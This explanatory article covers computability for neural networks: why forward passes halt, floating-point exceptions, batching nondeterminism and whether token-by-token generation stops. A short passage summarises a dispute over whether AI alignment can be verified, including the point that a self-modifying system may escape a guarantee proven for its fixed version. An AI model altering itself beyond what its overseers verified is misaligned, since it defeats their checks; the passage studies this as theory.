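# Does neural network inference always halt, and does that limit what AI can do?

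## What do halting, computable and decidable mean for a neural network?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. It dates from the 1930s, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post each defined such a procedure exactly, and Turing and Church proved that at least one well-posed problem of logic has no procedure that solves it. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind present-day chatbots and image recognisers, is also a procedure. It turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, using multipliers learned from data. The theorems of computability theory therefore apply to neural networks as they do to every other program. Their consequences for neural networks are less obvious, because people use the word "model" both for a short calculation with a definite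 end and for software that may run for days.

### Turing machines and functions

The usual model of a procedure is the Turing machine, an imaginary device with a tape of unlimited length. The tape consists of squares that hold one symbol each. A head scans one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. A fixed table of rules does the rest: for each combination of state and scanned symbol, it gives the symbol to write, the direction to move in and the next state. Written as a function, the table is

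$$\delta : Q \times \Sigma \to \Sigma \times \{L, R\} \times Q,$$

where $Q$ is the set of states, $\Sigma$ is the set of symbols, and $L$ and $R$ stand for left and right. To halt is to reach an end after finitely many steps, which for a Turing machine means entering a special halting state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a machine that adds two numbers. The tape holds a number $n$ as a row of $n+1$ ones, so 3 + 4 appears as four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine erases the leftmost one, moves right, replaces the zero with a one, returns to the left end, erases one more one and halts. The remaining eight ones represent 7. Another machine in the same entry has two states. It alternates between writing a zero and writing a one, stepping right each time, and never halts because none of its rules leads to a halting state.

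Whether a program halts can also depend on its input. For example, a program could receive a whole number $n$ and try 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number whose square is $n$. It returns 3 when given 9, but searches forever when given 10. The function it computes is partial because it has a value at 9 but none at 10. A total function, such as doubling, has a value on every input, so a program that computes it always halts. A function is computable if some program returns the right value on every input where the function is defined, so doubling and the square-root function are both computable.

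A program can run forever without repeating itself. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) illustrate this in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* with a search for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. In a slightly adapted version of their example, a program takes a number $n$ and looks for the first such pair above $n$. If there are infinitely many pairs, the program halts on every input, but mathematicians do not know whether there are. If there are only finitely many, then for a large enough $n$ the program will keep testing larger numbers forever, never repeating itself.

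A yes-or-no question about a set of inputs is decidable if a single program halts with the right answer on every input in the set. "Is $n$ prime?" is decidable because a program can try dividing $n$ by each whole number from 2 to $n-1$ and then stop.

Turing described a universal machine, which reads the rule table of any other machine from its own tape and imitates that machine step by step. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory. Python is Turing complete, but a pocket calculator that only adds is not. The condition about memory matters because a real computer with $M$ bits of memory has only $2^M$ possible states, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis,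 which says that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can. The thesis has no proof, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion, but nobody has found a counterexample. Because of this thesis, writers on the subject use "machine", "program" and "algorithm" interchangeably.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether an arbitrary program halts on an arbitrary input. The problem is undecidable. If some program $H$ always halted with the right answer, we could use it to build a program $q$ that takes the text of a program $p$ as input. First $q$ runs $H$ to find out whether $p$ halts when given its own text as input. If $H$ answers yes, $q$ loops forever. If $H$ answers no, $q$ halts. When we run $q$ on its own text, it halts only if $H$ answered that it wouldn't, and it runs forever only if $H$ answered that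 it would. Either way $H$ is wrong, so no such $H$ exists.

Hamkins and Nenu did not find this argument in Turing's 1936 paper, though textbooks often credit it to that paper. The word "halt" does not appear there, and Turing designed his machines to print digits forever. He did prove that a closely related question, whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, is undecidable. The self-referential argument about stopping appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" appears in Martin Davis's 1958 book.

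The proof rules out a single program that always finishes and correctly determines, for every program, whether it halts. Weaker methods are still possible. Running a program and waiting will eventually confirm that it halts if it does, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never halts. For a restricted class of programs, the question may be trivial. If a programming language has no way to repeat a step an unlimited number of times, every program in it halts, so a checker that always prints "yes" decides the halting question for that language.

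Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from halting to nearly every other property of a program's behaviour. No program can decide, for arbitrary programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem covers only properties of the relation between inputs and outputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives whether a machine's description has at most 100 states as an example of a property outside the theorem. A program can decide this by counting the states.

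The proof shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program computes the square of its input. To find out whether a program $a$ halts on an input $i$, we could write a new program that takes a number $n$, runs $a$ on $i$, discards the result and then returns $n^2$. If $a$ halts on $i$, the new program computes squares. If $a$ runs forever, the new program never returns anything. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether $a$ halts on $i$, for any $a$ and $i$, which no program can do. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial property.

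### One case and infinitely many

A problem is undecidable when it has infinitely many cases and no single program answers all of them correctly. A single question with a single answer always has a decider. For example, suppose the question is whether the twin-prime program above halts on every input. A program that prints "yes" and a program that prints "no" cover both possible answers, so one of them is a correct decider. Nobody knows which, because of a gap in number theory and not because the question is undecidable.

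The same holds for any finite list of yes-or-no questions. A list of $k$ questions has $2^k$ possible answer sheets, one of which is right. A program that stores that sheet and looks up the answers decides the list. For instance, there is a program that decides which of the first million Turing machines (in some fixed numbering) halt when started on a blank tape, although knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone write it.

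A question about one fixed machine can be undecidable if the machine has infinitely many possible inputs. Davis introduced the halting problem separately for each machine: given a starting situation, will this machine eventually stop? A universal machine's inputs include encodings of all programs, and Hamkins and Nenu explain that the halting problem for this one machine is exactly as hard as the general one. If a machine has only finitely many possible inputs, there is a finite list of cases, so a decider exists.

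### Feedforward networks and transformers

A feedforward network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, called the activation function, to the sum. For example, if a unit receives 3 and 1, has the weights 2 and −4, and adds the constant 1, the sum is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. A common activation function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so this unit passes on 3. The numbers move through the layers in one direction. Training sets the weights, which ordinarily stay fixed during inference, when people use the trained network.

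The transformer is the network design behind most large language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the first step converts each token into a list of numbers. Every layer then does two things. In the attention step, it computes for each position a weighted average of information from the positions that this one can draw on (in a model that writes text, itself and the earlier ones), with larger weights where the content matches better. After that, a small feedforward network processes each position separately. At the end comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as an estimate of which token is likely to follow. The context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, limits the length of the input. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, a conference poster on the computing power of transformers,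 accordingly write the transformer as a function

$$T : \Sigma^N \to \Delta(\Sigma),$$

where $\Sigma$ is now the vocabulary, $N$ is the length of the window and $\Delta(\Sigma)$ is the set of probability distributions over tokens. They hold the window, the weights and the precision of the numbers fixed.

### Four objects that share a name

A forward pass is one evaluation of a network, from its input through every layer to its output. In a language model, one forward pass produces only probabilities for the next token.

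Language models generate text by running the network in a loop. A decoding rule picks a token from the network's output probabilities, for example always the most probable one, and the software appends it to the input for the next forward pass. This is called autoregressive generation. The loop usually stops when the rule picks a special end token. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, include this token in their informal definition of a language model, which, given any string, assigns a probability to each ordinary symbol and to the end symbol. The definition doesn't guarantee that the end symbol will ever appear. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint of their later article, note that developers deal with this by stopping the loop after a fixed number of steps.

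An agent is a model that a surrounding program calls repeatedly and supplies with tools and outside memory. For example, the program might send the model a bug report, run the code that comes back, save the results in a file and call the model again with part of that file in its context window. Cui and colleagues use the term "context manager" for the component that keeps the record, selects what goes into the window and carries out tool calls. They observe that if one of the tools can run arbitrary Python code, the whole system is trivially Turing complete. Each forward pass is still the same bounded calculation.

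The remaining object is a program that answers a question about a forward pass, a generation loop or an agent by analysing it. Melo and colleagues describe a verifier that receives the code of a model and the code of a judge, a function that approves or rejects outputs. The verifier has to determine whether the judge would approve the model's output on every possible input. The halting problem and Rice's theorem are results about analysers of this sort. Where Rice's theorem applies, no verifier can work for all programs, but a particular program that it was supposed to examine may still halt every time. "The model always halts" can be true of a forward pass and false of the agent built around it, so readers need to know which object such a claim is about before they can assess it.

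### What is in dispute

People disagree about what follows once a system is known to halt. One contested inference is that a program can then check the system completely. Melo and colleagues defend a version of this for networks whose input has a fixed length of $L$ bits. A program can try all $2^L$ possible inputs, so alignment (whether the system does what its designers intended) becomes "decidable, though intractable". Gumbau Mezquita replies that this gives decidability for one fixed system only, and that the guarantee does not extend to whatever the system becomes if it modifies itself. The two claims are mathematically compatible, since the first concerns a finite set of inputs and the second an unlimited range of systems. The dispute is over which one describes the AI that people worry about. The other contested inference is that always halting limits how intelligent a system can become.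 The blog post *Neural networks computational power* supplies a premise for it, that general intelligence requires Turing completeness. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a single call of a transformer is a strictly limited computation but still gives a median date of about 2030 for artificial general intelligence.

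## Does a single pass through a network always halt?

A forward pass through an ordinary feedforward network or transformer always halts, because the network's design and the input's length fix the possible operations before the calculation begins.

### A finite list of operations

We can draw the calculation as a graph. Each operation is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second uses the result of the first. Because no layer feeds an earlier one, the graph is acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the same node. We can therefore number the operations $v_1, \dots, v_m$ so that each one uses only inputs, weights and the results of lower-numbered operations.

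Suppose that operation $v_i$ takes at most $c_i$ machine steps once its arguments are ready. We show by induction that the first $k$ operations finish within $c_1 + \dots + c_k$ steps. For $k = 0$ there is nothing to do. If the claim holds for the first $k$ operations, then everything that $v_{k+1}$ needs is ready by that time, and $v_{k+1}$ finishes at most $c_{k+1}$ steps later. The whole pass therefore takes at most

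$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

steps. The proof would fail if the graph contained a cycle, because the calculation would then need some rule for when to stop going round. It would also fail if a single operation could take arbitrarily long. Networks mostly use additions, multiplications, comparisons, divisions, square roots and exponentials, and processors calculate each of these in a bounded number of instructions. Branches do no harm either. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so the router chooses among finitely many finite lists of operations, and the longest list gives the bound.

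A network of three units shows the count. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

All weights are 1 or −1 and all the added constants are 0. For the inputs 5 and 3, the hidden units give $\max(0, 2) = 2$ and $\max(0, -2) = 0$, so the output is 2, the distance between the inputs. Each unit does two multiplications and two additions (one to add the products and one to add the constant), and each hidden unit also compares its sum with zero. The network therefore does 14 operations for any pair of inputs.

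Twelve of the 14 operations are multiplications and additions, two for each of the six weights. The usual estimate for language models counts the same way. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs about $2N$ operations per token if it has $N$ parameters, or about 140 billion operations for 70 billion parameters. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens in the attention step. If a token draws on $n$ positions, each layer computes $n$ matching scores and a weighted average of $n$ lists of numbers, which adds roughly $4nd$ operations when each list has $d$ entries. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and $d = 8{,}192$, so 10,000 positions add about 26 billion operations. Longer texts require more operations, but the context window limits $n$ and therefore the total.

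### When the arithmetic goes wrong

For the pass to compute a total function, each operation must also return something on every input. Division by zero and results too large to represent seem to violate this requirement. A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, much like a number in scientific notation. The common 16-bit format keeps 11 significant binary digits, and its largest finite number is 65,504, so it cannot represent 60,000 + 60,000 as a finite number.

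The floating-point standard IEEE 754 (IEEE, 2019) specifies a default response to five kinds of exception. The processor delivers a substitute result, usually sets a flag that the program can check later, and continues.

| Exception | Example | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid operation | 0/0, or ∞ − ∞ | NaN ("not a number") |
| Division by zero | 1/0 | An infinity with the appropriate sign |
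| Overflow | 60,000 + 60,000 in 16 bits | An infinity, when rounding to nearest |
| Underflow | 0.0001 × 0.0001 in 16 bits | The rounded result, here 0 |
| Inexact | 1/3 | The rounded result |

If both inputs of the three-unit network are $+\infty$, each hidden unit calculates ∞ − ∞ and gets NaN. If the activation function passes NaN on, the output is also NaN. This output is useless, but the network still halts after the same 14 operations. Software that tries to pick a token from NaN probabilities may fail, but only after the forward pass has finished.

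Programmers can change the default. According to Oracle's documentation, a program can enable a "trap" for an exception. The operating system then interrupts the program when the exception occurs, and aborts it unless the program has code to handle the interruption. NAG, a maker of numerical software, describes a compiler whose programs terminate on overflow, division by zero or an invalid operand unless the user asks for non-stop arithmetic. With such settings the program still always halts, but the function it computes may be partial, because a pass that aborts returns no value.

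### Layers that choose their own number of steps

Some designs let the data determine how long a layer runs. Alex Graves proposed one in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state from each item to the next. Graves let it update the state several times per item and added a halting unit, whose output after each update is a score between 0 and 1. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) applies the method and compares it to a while loop, the programming construct that repeats a step until some condition holds. The loop ends at the first step $N$ for which

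$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $p_n$ is the score at step $n$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant such as 0.01. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25 end the loop after three steps.

This rule doesn't guarantee that the sum will reach the threshold. If the scores are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the sum never exceeds 1/2. Rounding can also keep the sum too low. A constant score of 0.0001 should reach 0.99 after 9,900 steps, but a running total in 16-bit floats stops growing at 0.25, because the next larger number in that format is about 0.00024 away and rounding discards any addition smaller than half that gap. Graves added a penalty for each extra step to the quantity that training minimises, which encourages the network to stop early but can't force it to.

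Designers guarantee halting by limiting the number of steps. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applies the idea to image recognition, where the loop runs through a block of $L$ units. The designers fix the score of the last unit at 1, which forces the loop to stop there if it hasn't already. *Reasoning with Memory Augmented Neural Networks for Language Comprehension* (2016) describes a network that answers questions about texts, with a learned stopping rule and a maximum of $T$ steps. If the network hasn't stopped by step $T$, it must give the answer it has then.

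Deep equilibrium models, which Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2019, replace a stack of layers with a single layer $f$. For an input $x$, the software looks for a state $z$ that the layer leaves unchanged, so that $z = f(z, x)$. The simplest method is to apply the layer repeatedly until the state stops changing, which may never happen. For example, the layer $f(z) = \max(0, 1 - z)$ leaves 0.5 unchanged, but applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever.

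For some layers we can calculate in advance how many iterations will be enough. If each application at least halves the distance between any two states, 20 applications reduce the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of at least a million. But rounding may keep the state moving between neighbouring values, so a program that stops only when the change is very small might never stop. Practical solvers use faster methods than plain repetition, but they also need a maximum number of iterations, after which they return the latest state whether or not it has settled. With this limit, the proof of halting applies again, because a loop that runs at most $K$ times is equivalent to $K$ consecutive copies of its body with the option to exit early, and those copies form an acyclic graph.

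### The same input can give different answers

A pass that always halts need not always give the same answer to the same prompt. ISO/IEC's *Floating-point arithmetic* (2020), the international edition of the IEEE standard, specifies that the input data, the sequence of operations and the number formats together determine the result. If the sequence changes, the result can change too. In 16-bit floats,

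$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

Between 2048 and 4096, this format can represent only even numbers. The sum 2048 + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rounding rule rounds it to 2048. Adding 1 a second time gives 2048 again, whereas adding 2 at once gives 2050, which the format can represent.

Adding more numbers makes more results possible. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) includes a test with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Shuffling them 10,000 times and adding them in each order produced 102 different sums.

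Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide the work among many cores. A kernel, the program for an operation such as matrix multiplication, may keep a whole sum on one core or split it into parts and combine the partial results at the end. Horace He found that a typical language model's forward pass contains no operation that adds results in the unpredictable order in which cores finish, and concluded that this common explanation for varying outputs was mistaken. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was bit-for-bit identical.

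He traced the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels split their sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. If exactly the same set of requests arrives again, the server produces the same output. But a user cannot control the other requests, and so sees answers change for no apparent reason. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) still lists the scheduling of parallel threads as a cause alongside batch size, but He's repeated multiplication is evidence against this for ordinary inference.

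The rounding differences are tiny, and usually the most probable token stays the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* explains that when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and from then on the model is continuing a different text. Horace He asked the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", always choosing the most probable token. The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City". When He switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. These kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26.

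Later work has reduced the slowdown and found further sources of variation. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that serving software also uses the batch size to decide which kernel to run, and two kernels that compute the same sum may round it differently. With SGLang, a widely used serving program, they changed only the load on the server and got different answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Their system fixes these choices in advance. On two models it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes in existing software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model, describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead. Batch invariance is still easy to lose. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, a study of kernels that AI agents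 write, confirmed 19 violations among 83 released artifacts.

Even batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only while the model, software and processor type stay the same, as *DiFR* (2025) notes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which changing the number format, or the number or type of GPUs, altered the outputs and accuracy of reasoning models. According to *DiFR*, other users' requests can also affect which sub-networks process a given token in mixture-of-experts models that limit how many tokens each sub-network accepts. The resulting differences would remain even in exact arithmetic.

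Xin and colleagues write the output as

$$y = F(x, s;\, M, D, T;\, B),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the random seed, $M$ the model, $D$ the hardware and software, $T$ the settings that they fix in advance, and $B$ the state of the batch. A system is batch-invariant if changing $B$ never changes $y$. The halting proof covers every choice of these arguments, because adding the same numbers in another order still takes finitely many additions. But unless the system is batch-invariant, there is no such thing as *the* output for a given prompt, model and machine. This also complicates attempts to prove properties of a network, since a proof for exact arithmetic may not survive rounding.

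### Real numbers with infinitely many digits

Mathematicians often describe networks in terms of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks with arbitrary real weights can do things that no Turing machine can. A simplified version of the idea starts by numbering all Turing machines. Let $w$ be a decimal fraction whose $i$-th digit is 1 if machine $i$ halts on a blank tape and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that $w$ begins 0.1011. To extract the third digit, a network multiplies $w$ by 10 and discards the whole part, which leaves 0.011. Repeating this step leaves 0.11. Multiplying by 10 once more gives 1.1, and the 1 before the decimal point means that machine 3 halts.

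This procedure stops for every $i$ and correctly answers an undecidable question, but only because the digits of $w$ already encode the answers. No program can print those digits, because such a program would solve the halting problem, so nobody could build the network. Recurrent networks with rational weights (fractions of whole numbers) are no more powerful than Turing machines.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that any random noise in the units, however small, also removes the extra power and reduces such networks to finite automata, which have finitely many states and no tape. The values of the units lie within a bounded range, and noise blurs values that are close together, so the network can reliably distinguish only finitely many states. In the example above, an error of 0.001 in $w$ spoils the third digit, and each multiplication by 10 makes the error ten times larger.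 Rounding, though not random, also destroys all digits beyond a certain point, so Siegelmann and Sontag's result gives no extra power to a network on a digital computer.

A more realistic treatment of real numbers goes back to Turing. The program receives each real number as a sequence of fractions that approach it, with a known limit on the error of each fraction, and must produce a similar sequence for the output. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, and note that a network with computable weights and a computable activation function computes a computable function. A program can therefore calculate the network's output to any requested accuracy in finitely many steps. For example, if we know $x$ to within 0.001, we also know $\max(0, x)$ to within 0.001.

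The guarantee fails when the program has to choose between classes that meet at an exact threshold. Suppose a classifier puts an input in class 1 if the network's output is greater than 0, and in class 2 otherwise. If the true output is exactly 0, the program may find that it lies within 0.01 of zero, then within 0.001, then within 0.0001, and so on, but it can never rule out that the output is slightly positive. If it answers only after ruling out the other class, it runs forever on this input. Boche and colleagues prove that on a connected range of inputs, such as all numbers between 0 and 1, no classifier with more than one class is computable in this sense. The problem disappears if there is a gap between the classes. If one class is the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other is the numbers between 2 and 3, the program can check whether the input is below 1.5.

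Floating-point arithmetic compares rounded numbers, so the comparison always finishes, but an input close to the boundary may be misclassified.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Training is a separate computation that takes data and produces weights. In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen published *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, which deals with problems such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements. They proved that for some well-behaved classes of problems, accurate networks exist but no training algorithm can reliably find them from approximate data. For any whole number $K$ greater than 2, there are classes for which some algorithm computes a network accurate to $K-1$ digits, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, achieves $K$ digits with probability above one half.

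Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok reached related results about image reconstruction, and with Vit Fojtik they have since proved a more general theorem about learning a network from examples of its behaviour. For any learning algorithm, any number of examples $n$ and any distance $\varepsilon$, there is a network with computable weights that the algorithm cannot recover. Whichever $n$ examples it receives, the algorithm returns weights further than $\varepsilon$ from every set of weights that gives the same function as the network.

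The proof uses pairs of networks that behave almost identically but have very different weights. One network could output 0 everywhere, while the other outputs 0 except for a narrow spike of height 0.001 whose sides have a slope of 1,000. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.001, but the second network needs a large weight to produce that slope. More generally, if the spike has height $1/k$ and slope $k$, the outputs get closer as $k$ grows, while the difference between the weights grows without limit. A learning algorithm that reads real numbers through approximations has to choose weights after reading finitely many digits, so it must choose similar weights for sufficiently similar data, and those weights are far from correct for at least one of the two networks.

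These theorems limit the search for a network's weights. They don't affect the proof that a forward pass halts, because a forward pass starts with weights already chosen. The theorems show that no single procedure can compute suitable weights from the data in every case. For any one training problem with a good network whose weights are computable, some program does compute those weights, just as some program prints the right answer to an open question about twin primes. Actual training runs also halt, because developers limit the number of updates, but there is no general guarantee that the weights they return are the right ones.

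Boche and colleagues also show how much the impossibility depends on requiring an exact answer. An algorithm can go through all networks of a given design with rational weights, test each on the examples, and stop when it finds one whose outputs are within a chosen error. The search always ends, because rational weights can approximate any real weights as closely as we like. But it would be far too slow in practice, and by itself it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the examples. If the data and weights are whole numbers, an algorithm can match the examples exactly, and if there are only finitely many possible inputs, it can compute any classifier from a table of answers.

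Digital computers work with discrete values, but many of the problems they are used for, such as interpreting a physical measurement, are continuous. Someone has to replace the continuous problem with a discrete one. Boche and colleagues prove that if the original function is not computable and the permitted error is small enough, no algorithm can determine for every input whether the discrete version is within that error. They say it is unclear how much non-computability limits the performance of deep learning in practice.

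## Does a language model that writes token by token always stop?

Every forward pass ends, but nothing in the network limits the number of passes. If the decoding rule never picks the end token, the model will go on writing as long as the software keeps calling it.

Deployed systems stop anyway because the software limits the number of tokens. For example, in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) ended every run at the end token or after about 32,000 tokens, whichever came first. With a limit of $L$ tokens, the program makes at most $L$ forward passes and always halts, although the text may break off before the answer. Whether the run would have ended without the limit depends on how the decoding rule picks tokens.

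### Greedy decoding must stop or repeat

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ ordinary tokens plus the end token, and the model uses only a sliding window of the last $K$ tokens, so each new token pushes out the oldest one. If the weights are fixed and the arithmetic is reproducible, the window determines the next token and therefore the next window.

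There are $V^K$ possible windows. A run that has picked $V^K$ ordinary tokens has passed through $V^K + 1$ windows, counting the first, so at least one window has occurred twice. After the second occurrence the run does exactly what it did after the first, and so it never ends. (A prompt shorter than $K$ tokens only adds the steps needed to fill the window.)

A model with two ordinary tokens, a and b, and a window of three tokens has $2^3 = 8$ possible windows. The following table completely defines one such model.

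| Window | Most probable next token | New window |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | b | aab |
| aab | a | aba |
| aba | a | baa |
| baa | b | aab |
| bba | b | bab |
| bab | b | abb |
| abb | b | bbb |
| bbb | end token | none |

Starting from bba, the model writes three more b's and stops. Starting from aaa, it writes baabaabaa... forever, because the window aab keeps recurring. Only four of the eight windows lead to the end token. In any model of this size, a run that ends must do so by the eighth pick, because repeating a window would make it loop forever.

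Whether such a model halts is therefore decidable. A program can generate the text, keep a list of the windows, and stop at the end token or at the first repeated window. The same program works for every network with a finite window, whereas no program can decide halting for all Turing machines. Such a model also cannot write an endless text that never settles into repetition, such as the digits of π. These conclusions do not hold for a system with unbounded context or outside memory.

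For realistic sizes the bound is enormous. With $V = K = 100{,}000$, the number of windows is

$$(10^5)^{100{,}000} = 10^{500{,}000}.$$

A machine checking $10^{18}$ windows per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$ by now. The bound proves that the question is decidable, but checking every window would take too long to be practical.

A short loop can be detected much sooner. Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *Non-Halting Queries*, consider a model that writes $b$ tokens and then starts repeating a cycle of $c$ tokens. They prove that, under greedy decoding with a window of $w$ tokens, the run never ends if and only if the cycle is still repeating after $b + c + w$ tokens. By then the window contains only the cycle and is identical to the window $c$ tokens earlier. Before that point, the window still contains part of the prompt or the opening text, which could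 lead the model out of the loop. For example, if a cycle of 20 tokens begins after 500 tokens and the window holds 100,000, this check can be made after 100,520 tokens.

The theorem requires that the same window always produce the same token. Without batch-invariant kernels, a change in the server's load could change the token and so end a loop.

### Stored activations make the state larger

To avoid repeating work, the software stores some of the intermediate results for each position in a cache for later attention steps to read. When the oldest token leaves the window, the software can delete that token's entries. But the remaining entries still reflect the deleted token, because the network calculated them while that token was in the window. Two identical windows can therefore have different caches and lead to different next tokens, so a repeated window no longer proves that the run will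 repeat.

The argument still works if the state includes the cache. A cache of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ possible contents, so there are at most $V^K \cdot 2^B$ states. For example, a cache that stores 100,000 numbers of 16 bits for each of 100,000 tokens has $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ bits, or about $10^{48{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents. That is far more than the number of windows but still finite. The argument also requires a fixed number of bits for any counter that affects the calculation, such as a position number.

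Old text has limited influence through the cache too. Each attention layer can carry information forward by at most $K - 1$ positions, so in a network with $N$ layers the next token depends on at most the last $N(K-1) + 1$ tokens. If the calculation uses only the distances between tokens, not their absolute positions, the test for endless repetition works with $N(K-1) + 1$ in place of $w$.

### Random sampling and tightness

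Many systems pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program with a finite memory. If we count that memory as part of the state, the run must again stop or repeat, though it may repeat only after an extremely long time. With truly random numbers, a run can return to the same state and continue differently each time, so it is more useful to ask how probable an endless text is.

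Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model tight if the probability of an infinite text is zero. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the model picks the end token at step $n$, given that it has not done so before. The probability that the run is still going after step $N$ is the product of the probabilities of not stopping:

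$$(1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) \cdots (1 - p_N).$$

If no $p_n$ equals 1, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the sum $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \dots$ is infinite. If some $p_n$ equals 1, the run certainly ends by that step. In a real model, the end token's probability depends on the text so far, so $p_n$ is its average over all texts that have not yet ended, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that $p_n = 1/n$, starting at $n = 2$. The product is

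$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{3}{4} \cdots \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac{1}{N},$$

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This tends to zero, so the run ends with certainty. Some runs are extremely long, however. One in a million is still going after a million steps, and the average length is infinite.

Now suppose that $p_n = 1/n^2$, again starting at $n = 2$. Since $1 - 1/n^2 = \frac{(n-1)(n+1)}{n^2}$, the product is

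$$\frac{1 \cdot 3}{2 \cdot 2} \cdot \frac{2 \cdot 4}{3 \cdot 3} \cdots \frac{(N-1)(N+1)}{N \cdot N} = \frac{N+1}{2N}.$$

The probability of still running tends to one half, so half of all runs never end. By step 10 it has fallen to 0.55, and nearly every run that gets that far continues forever. The model can produce the end token at every step, but the token's probability falls too fast to guarantee that a run ends.

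Du and colleagues construct a small recurrent network in which about 30% of runs never end. Its state grows by 1 with each token, so the probability of the end token at step $t$ is $1/(e^t + 1)$. In a second network, the state grows only logarithmically, so the probability falls like $1/(t+1)$ and every run ends with probability 1.

They also prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Attention computes weighted averages, and an average of vectors from a bounded region stays within bounds no matter how many vectors there are. After a fixed number of layers, the scores for the possible next tokens are therefore bounded too, however long the text becomes. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the end token's probability is always at least some positive constant $c$. The chance of still running after $n$ steps is at most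 $(1-c)^n$, which tends to zero.

The theorem gives a useful limit on length only if $c$ is reasonably large. The average length is at most $1/c$ tokens, so if $c$ is one in a billion, the limit is a billion tokens.

### When the probability is exactly zero

The proof holds only in exact arithmetic, where $e^{\text{score}}$ is never zero. In 16-bit floats, the smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. If the end token's score is 18 below the highest score, its probability is at most $e^{-18}$, or about 0.000000015, which rounds to zero. In 32-bit floats, this happens when the gap between the scores is about 104.

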